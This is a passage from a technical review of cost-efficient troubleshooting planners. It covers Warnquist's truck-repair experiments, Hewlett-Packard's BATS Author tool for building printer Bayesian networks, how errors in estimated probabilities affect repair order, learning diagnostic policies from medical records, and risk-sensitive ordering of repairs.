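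Sun and Weld's method did badly because its estimates were often too low. These underestimates made postponing an expensive repair look cheap, so the method kept choosing cheap steps that achieved little. Langseth and Jensen's method produced plans that cost only 2.5 to 4.3 per cent more than the best known plans. It used the cost of a plan that the mechanic could carry out as its estimate, and departed from that plan only when another step looked better.

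These gains from planning are much smaller than the 32 per cent for the fuel injection system. The two comparisons used different systems and different baseline methods, and the baseline here, the adapted version of Langseth and Jensen's method, already accounted for disassembly. This suggests that much of the earlier saving came from modelling the costs correctly, and less from searching further ahead.

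Without composite actions, the average planning time for the hard problems rose from 33 seconds to 542, and the planner solved only one of the very hard problems instead of nine. Including a cost for uncertainty in the lower bound helped much less, because most observations on the retarder are cheap compared with repairs. It reduced the average time for the hard problems from 38 seconds to 33.

The choice of search algorithm also affected the cost of the plans less than it affected planning time. Warnquist gave four other planners the same bounds and time limits as Iterative Bounding LAO∗. None of them solved any of the very hard problems, but the best of them produced plans that cost at most about 0.2 per cent more.

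### Accepting a small risk

Requiring certainty that no fault remains can be expensive. In the oil system, after repairing a faulty pump, the mechanic pays 40 for a test to rule out a 0.4 per cent chance that the sensor is also faulty. Suppose instead that the mechanic may stop early, but each fault left in the machine costs 1,100. Skipping the test then costs 4.4 on average (0.004 × 1,100), and the expected cost of the whole plan falls from 178.1 to 170.9.

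Warnquist tried the same change on the retarder, with a penalty of 10,000 for each remaining fault. The average cost, including expected penalties, fell by 2 to 5 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the problem. The average planning time for the hard problems fell from 33 seconds to 16, because the planner could ignore very unlikely faults.

Unreliable repairs have the opposite effect. When Warnquist gave each repair a 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the expected cost of the hard problems rose by only 1.3 per cent, but planning took five times as long. Every repair could now leave a fault behind, so the planner had to evaluate many more situations.

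### From the model to the workshop

Later work extends the method beyond the workshop. *Guided Integrated Remote and Workshop Troubleshooting of Heavy Trucks* (Warnquist, Nyberg and Biteus, 2014) presents a working prototype that combines remote diagnosis with workshop repairs. The prototype advises the driver, a help-desk operator and the mechanic, so troubleshooting can begin while the truck is still on the road. *Troubleshooting Trucks* (Warnquist, 2015) also covers buses.

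The diagnoser's probabilities are harder to compute in larger models. In *A Modeling Framework for Troubleshooting Automotive Systems*, Warnquist, Kvarnström and Doherty (2016) find that exact calculation is generally impractical in networks that change with each event, and they evaluate approximate methods instead.

There appears to be no published evidence that workshops use the system routinely. The savings on the fuel injection system and the retarder come from calculations and simulations in which the planner's model of the truck was correct. Warnquist and colleagues also tested incorrect models by adding random errors to the retarder's probabilities. Small errors made little difference to the cost of repair, but once the errors passed a certain size, the cost rose quickly.

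## Where the probabilities and costs come from

Every method so far requires figures for how likely each fault is, how often each repair works and what each step costs. In most of the simulations of cars, printers and trucks, the planner's figures were correct by construction. In practice, they come from experts or from records of past cases, and either can be wrong.

### Asking the printer experts

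When Hewlett-Packard's printer project began, only someone who understood Bayesian networks could build a model. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Bayesian-Network Troubleshooters* (Skaanning, 2013; first published in 2000) describes BATS Author, a program that removed this requirement. Printer experts enter causes, repairs and questions in ordinary terms, and the program builds the network.

The expert first arranges the causes of a problem in a tree. For light print, the main branches include the toner cartridge, the paper and the settings, and the cartridge may be defective or empty. The expert then gives the probability of each cause, assuming that the cause above it in the tree is present. In Skaanning's example, the cartridge causes 17.9 per cent of light-print problems. If the cartridge were empty in two thirds of those cases, the program would multiply the two figures to give an empty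 cartridge a probability of about 12 per cent.

These judgements run from the problem back to its causes, against the arrows in the network. That suits support staff, who see only printers that have already failed. It also means they compare a few causes at a time, instead of assigning tiny probabilities to dozens of them. The light-print list assigns 5.1 per cent to "other problem" to allow for causes that nobody thought of.

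For each repair, the expert lists the causes it can cure and estimates three probabilities:

- that the repair works if the user does it correctly and any replacement parts are sound
- that the user does it correctly
- that the parts are sound

The program calculates the probability that a repair works by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it depends on. If a new cartridge always cures the fault when it is sound and properly installed, and each of those conditions holds 95 per cent of the time, the repair works about 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying is correct only if the conditions are independent of each other and of the fault.

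For a question about a symptom, such as a light configuration page, the expert estimates how likely each answer is under each cause. For a question about something that might have created the problem, such as whether Hewlett-Packard made the toner cartridge, it is more natural to estimate how likely the cause is under each answer. Suppose 80 per cent of users say yes, and the cartridge is to blame in 12 per cent of those cases. The cartridge is to blame in 17.9 per cent of all cases, so it must be to blame in (17.9 − 0.8 × 12) / 0.2 = 41.5 per cent of the others. The program keeps such figures consistent by moving the related sliders together, then uses Bayes' rule to reverse the conditional probabilities for the network. An expert who cannot be that precise can click one to three arrows up or down, and the program finds probabilities that fit as many of these adjustments as possible.

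### How long it took, and how to check the result

Six or seven experts learned to use early versions of the program within a few days, although none of them knew anything about Bayesian networks beforehand. One of them built and validated a full set of 70 to 80 models for a printer in a month. By 2000 the project had about 200 models for four printers. The experts built only 30 to 40 of these from scratch, because a part such as the toner cartridge can cause many different problems and they could copy its description from a library. They still had to estimate its probability for each problem.

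Skaanning had no other tool to compare these times with, and gives no measure of how accurate the experts' figures were. One worry was that experts had to estimate how likely each cause was without knowing anything else about the case, whereas in their work they usually know the operating system and some symptoms. Another was that users must first pick the right model, and spots, bands and stripes on a page are easy to confuse. The project therefore put such problems into one larger model.

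The expert can catch some mistakes while building the model, since matching repairs to causes often reveals a cause that no repair fixes or a repair that fixes nothing. Wrong probabilities are harder to notice. Ottosen reports that experts like to test whether a finished model behaves as they expect, much as programmers test code, and may want to tell the program to swap two steps and adjust its numbers to match.

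Generated cases are one way to run such a test. A program picks a fault, draws the result of each step from the model, and shows the expert the resulting session. The expert can then object, for example, that a printer with an empty cartridge would never give that answer. Calculating the average cost of the same sessions would not expose the error, because the sessions come from the model being tested. However, an order that looks odd to an expert can still be a good one. The motorcycle mechanics' usual orders were often slower than the P-over-C order by their own estimates, so adjusting the model to match their habits would have made troubleshooting slower.

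### Putting time, money, risk and insult on one scale

The cost of a printer repair includes more than the time it takes. Skaanning combines four factors:

C = αT + βR + γM + δI.

T is the time in minutes, M is the money in dollars, R is the risk of breaking something else, and I is the insult to a user who hears an obvious suggestion, such as checking that the printer is on. Experts rate risk and insult from 0 to 4, averaging over the people who will use the troubleshooter. The weights α, β, γ and δ come from the experts' repeated choices between combinations of these four quantities.

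The insult rating can decide which step comes first. Suppose one minute counts as 1, each point of insult as 2 and each point of risk as 5. Checking the power switch takes half a minute and works 5 per cent of the time. Reinstalling the driver takes 10 minutes, has a risk of 1 and works 30 per cent of the time, so its efficiency is 0.30 / 15 = 0.02. Checking the switch has an efficiency of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for a novice who takes no offence, so it comes first. For an experienced user with an insult rating of 3, its efficiency is only 0.05 / 6.5 ≈ 0.008, so it comes second. A rating averaged over both kinds of user may suit neither, and Skaanning notes that versions of a model for different levels of expertise can use different weights.

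A weighted sum makes strong assumptions. It assumes that going from no risk to low risk is exactly as bad as going from high to very high, and that two mild insults are as bad as one that is twice as strong. It also assumes that the factors don't interact, so an insult adds the same cost whether or not the step is tedious. The zero point matters too, because adding the same amount to every cost can change the P-over-C order, although doubling every cost cannot.

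Ottosen accepts a conversion between units only when people understand how the two are related. Minutes can be converted to money because wages, equipment and lost production have known prices. Insulting a customer has no known price, so the weight given to it is a policy decision about how to treat customers. It would be reasonable to ask customers as well as experts what that weight should be.

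### What a wrong number costs

Suppose a device has one of two faults, and each repair always cures its own. Repair A costs 10 and B costs 20. If p is the probability that A is the right repair, the two orders have these expected costs:

A first: 10 + (1 − p) × 20

B first: 20 + p × 10

The two orders have the same expected cost when p = 1/3, and A should come first whenever p is higher. If the true value is 0.4, an expert's estimate of 0.9 does no harm, because A still comes first. An estimate of 0.3 is much closer to the true value, but it puts B first and raises the expected cost from 22 to 24.

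The penalty for choosing the wrong order is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two costs. Here it is (0.4 − 1/3) × 30 = 2. A small error can reverse the order only if the true probability is close to the threshold, where the two orders cost nearly the same. A large loss requires a much larger error, such as an expert's estimate of 0.3 when p is really 0.9, which raises the average cost from 12 to 29.

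Mistakes about costs affect the order in the same way. A should come first when its odds, p / (1 − p), are greater than its cost divided by B's, so overestimating A's cost by a factor of two is equivalent to halving its odds.

The harm from estimation errors is also limited for longer lists under the basic assumptions, provided that the repairs together can cure every fault. If each estimated probability is within a factor k of the truth, the calculated cost of any order is within a factor k of its true cost. The order that looks cheapest may therefore cost up to k times its calculated cost, and the calculated cost of the best order may be up to k times its true cost. Together these errors can raise the expected cost to at most k² times the minimum, or 1.44 times for estimates within a factor of 1.2. This fits the earlier tests on motorcycles and trucks, in which small errors did little harm.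 The limit does not apply to a fault that the model leaves out.

### Learning from finished repairs

Hewlett-Packard's troubleshooter used reports of successful sessions to correct experts' guesses. A report usually shows which repair worked, but not which fault was present. If a new toner cartridge fixes a light page, the cause may have been a defective cartridge or badly distributed toner. If the repair works equally well on both faults, a learning program could use their earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 to count the session as 3/7 of a case of the first and 4/7 of a case of the second. Because this split depends on the old estimates, many such sessions would show how common the two faults are together, but not which is more common.

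Another approach is to learn the strategy itself from past cases. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2011; first published in 2005) does this for medical diagnosis. Each test has a cost, as does a wrong diagnosis, and the goal is to minimise the expected total. In the paper's diabetes example, measuring body mass index costs 1 and an insulin test costs 22.78. Measuring body mass index first, and testing insulin only if the index is high, costs 28.99 on average. Testing insulin first leads to the same diagnoses but costs 40.14 on average.

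Their program searches for a strategy with AO∗, the method used for printers, but has no network to supply the probabilities. Instead, it estimates them by counting matching patients in the training data. Few patients match deep in the tree. If all three patients with a certain set of results were healthy, simple counting gives a zero probability of disease, so the program calculates no risk in sending the next such patient home.

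This leads to overfitting, where the strategy fits accidents in the training data. In one run, the strategy kept improving on the training patients, but after 350 steps of the search it got worse on new ones. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich tried several remedies. The Laplace correction adds one imaginary patient for each possible outcome. If three out of three patients were healthy, the estimated probability of health is then 4/5 rather than 1. If missing the disease costs 100, sending the patient home has an expected cost of 20 instead of 0. Another remedy, statistical pruning, abandons a branch of the search if its most optimistic cost is within the margin of error of the cost of the best complete plan found so far.

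They compared seven methods on five sets of medical records. Four were versions of AO∗, and three were greedy, including the myopic rule with a diagnosis in place of the repairs. They randomly split each set 20 times, with two thirds of the patients for training and one third for testing, and used five levels of cost for a wrong diagnosis. The table shows the best method for each set when all seven used the Laplace correction.

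| Records | Patients | Tests | Cost per test | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 345 | 5 | 7.27 to 9.86 | AO∗, stopped early |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 1 to 22.78 | Myopic rule |
| Heart disease | 297 | 13 | 1 to 102.90 | AO∗ with statistical pruning |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 1 | Most information per unit of cost |
| Heart scans | 267 | 22 | 1 | Myopic rule |

The Laplace correction helped every method on every set. AO∗ with the correction and statistical pruning was the only method with more wins than losses on all five sets. The myopic rule was best on two sets and worst on two others, heart disease and breast cancer. Many comparisons were ties, and the 20 splits shared patients, so the rankings are less certain than 100 comparisons per set might suggest. The researchers had to invent the costs of a wrong diagnosis and, for two sets, the costs of the tests.

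When probabilities are estimated from a few hundred cases, a more thorough search can make the strategy worse unless something restrains it. Earlier comparisons of planners had treated a more thorough search as an improvement whose only drawback was computing time. It is unclear how far the newer finding applies to repair, because the method does not allow for attempted repairs. It also needs records in which every patient had every test, whereas a repair log normally stops at the first success.

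In *An Identifiable Cost-Aware Causal Decision-Making Framework Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate from data how the parts of a system affect one another, then look for the lowest-cost change that would probably have prevented an abnormal result. In their example, an earthquake has damaged a power station and a data centre is running on its backup supply. Repairing the station would take too long, so the better choice is to add fuel to the generator. The method picks a single intervention for the present state. It does not address the central problem in troubleshooting, which is planning what to try next if that intervention fails.

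### When the average is the wrong goal

A company that repairs thousands of printers can reasonably minimise the average cost, because expensive and cheap sessions balance out. Someone with one broken machine and a deadline may care more about avoiding a very long repair. Ottosen makes a similar point about quiz-show contestants who stop while they are ahead, even though playing on has a higher expected prize. He considers this wise because they will not be on the show often enough for the average to matter.

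The standard reply is to replace costs with utilities, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for the person. Expected cost is the special case in which every extra dollar or minute is equally bad. For someone who fears large totals, the utility at each leaf of the decision tree falls faster and faster as the total rises. Rolling back the tree still works with these utilities, but sorting usually does not.

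There is one important exception. Suppose a session with total cost t is as bad as e^(λt), where a larger λ means a greater fear of high costs. Let A and B be neighbours in a sequence of independent repairs, and let S be the amount spent before them. They contribute the following to the expected badness:

A before B: pA · e^(λ(S + CA)) + pB · e^(λ(S + CA + CB))

B before A: pB · e^(λ(S + CB)) + pA · e^(λ(S + CA + CB))

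The factor e^(λS) cancels, so the comparison does not depend on what the repairer has already spent. A should come first when

pA / (1 − e^(−λCA)) > pB / (1 − e^(−λCB)).

Sorting by this ratio therefore gives the best order. When λ is close to zero, the denominator is almost proportional to the cost and the ratio gives the P-over-C order. When λ is very large, the denominator is almost 1 and the most likely repair comes first. *Risk-sensitive decision-theoretic diagnosis* (Shayman and Fernandez-Gaucherand, 2001) uses exponential utility to order tests for faults or intruders in computer networks. It also allows for random test costs and tests that must follow others.

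In the car example, the P-over-C order was battery, starter, fuel. It costs 10 with probability 0.40, 50 with probability 0.55 and 55 with probability 0.05. Trying the starter first costs 40, 50 or 55, with probabilities 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. This raises the average cost from 34.25 to 44.75 but lowers the chance of spending 50 or more from 60 to 45 per cent. Under the exponential rule, the starter should come first only if every extra 10 makes the outcome more than about 3.6 times as bad. Few drivers are that averse to a large repair bill, so the ordinary rule works well here.

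Other attitudes to risk do not lead to such a convenient rule. In *There are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules*, Rothkopf and Smith (1984) study the equivalent scheduling problem, in which each job's cost depends on when it finishes. They prove that sorting by a simple index is optimal only for linear costs and a certain class of exponential ones. According to *Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices* (1994), recalculating the index after each job does not help either.

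The P-over-C order may not give the best chance of fixing the car within a fixed budget. If the driver can spend at most 45, the starter and fuel should come first, with a 60 per cent chance of success, compared with 40 per cent for the P-over-C order. With a budget of 50, the starter and battery should come first, with a 95 per cent chance, and fuel last. Choosing the repairs that fit into a budget and have the highest total probability is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although programs can solve it quickly when the costs are small whole numbers.

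Another option is to minimise a mixture of the average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes vary. *A random maintenance scheduling model to reduce fault diagnosis time* (2012) does this for the order of diagnostic tests. The mixture is easy to explain, but it counts unusually good outcomes against an order as well as bad ones. In the car example, the standard deviation is 19.8 for the P-over-C order and 5.4 for starting with the starter, largely because the first order has a 40 per cent chance of costing only 10. A driver who minimised the sum of the two measures would choose the starter first, giving up that chance partly because it makes the bill less predictable.

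Fear of a large bill also makes a fixed-price service call more attractive. In the earlier example with two equally likely faults, trying the repairs costs either 6 or 12, for an average of 9, while the call always costs 10. Someone who could not afford 12 would be right to call at once.
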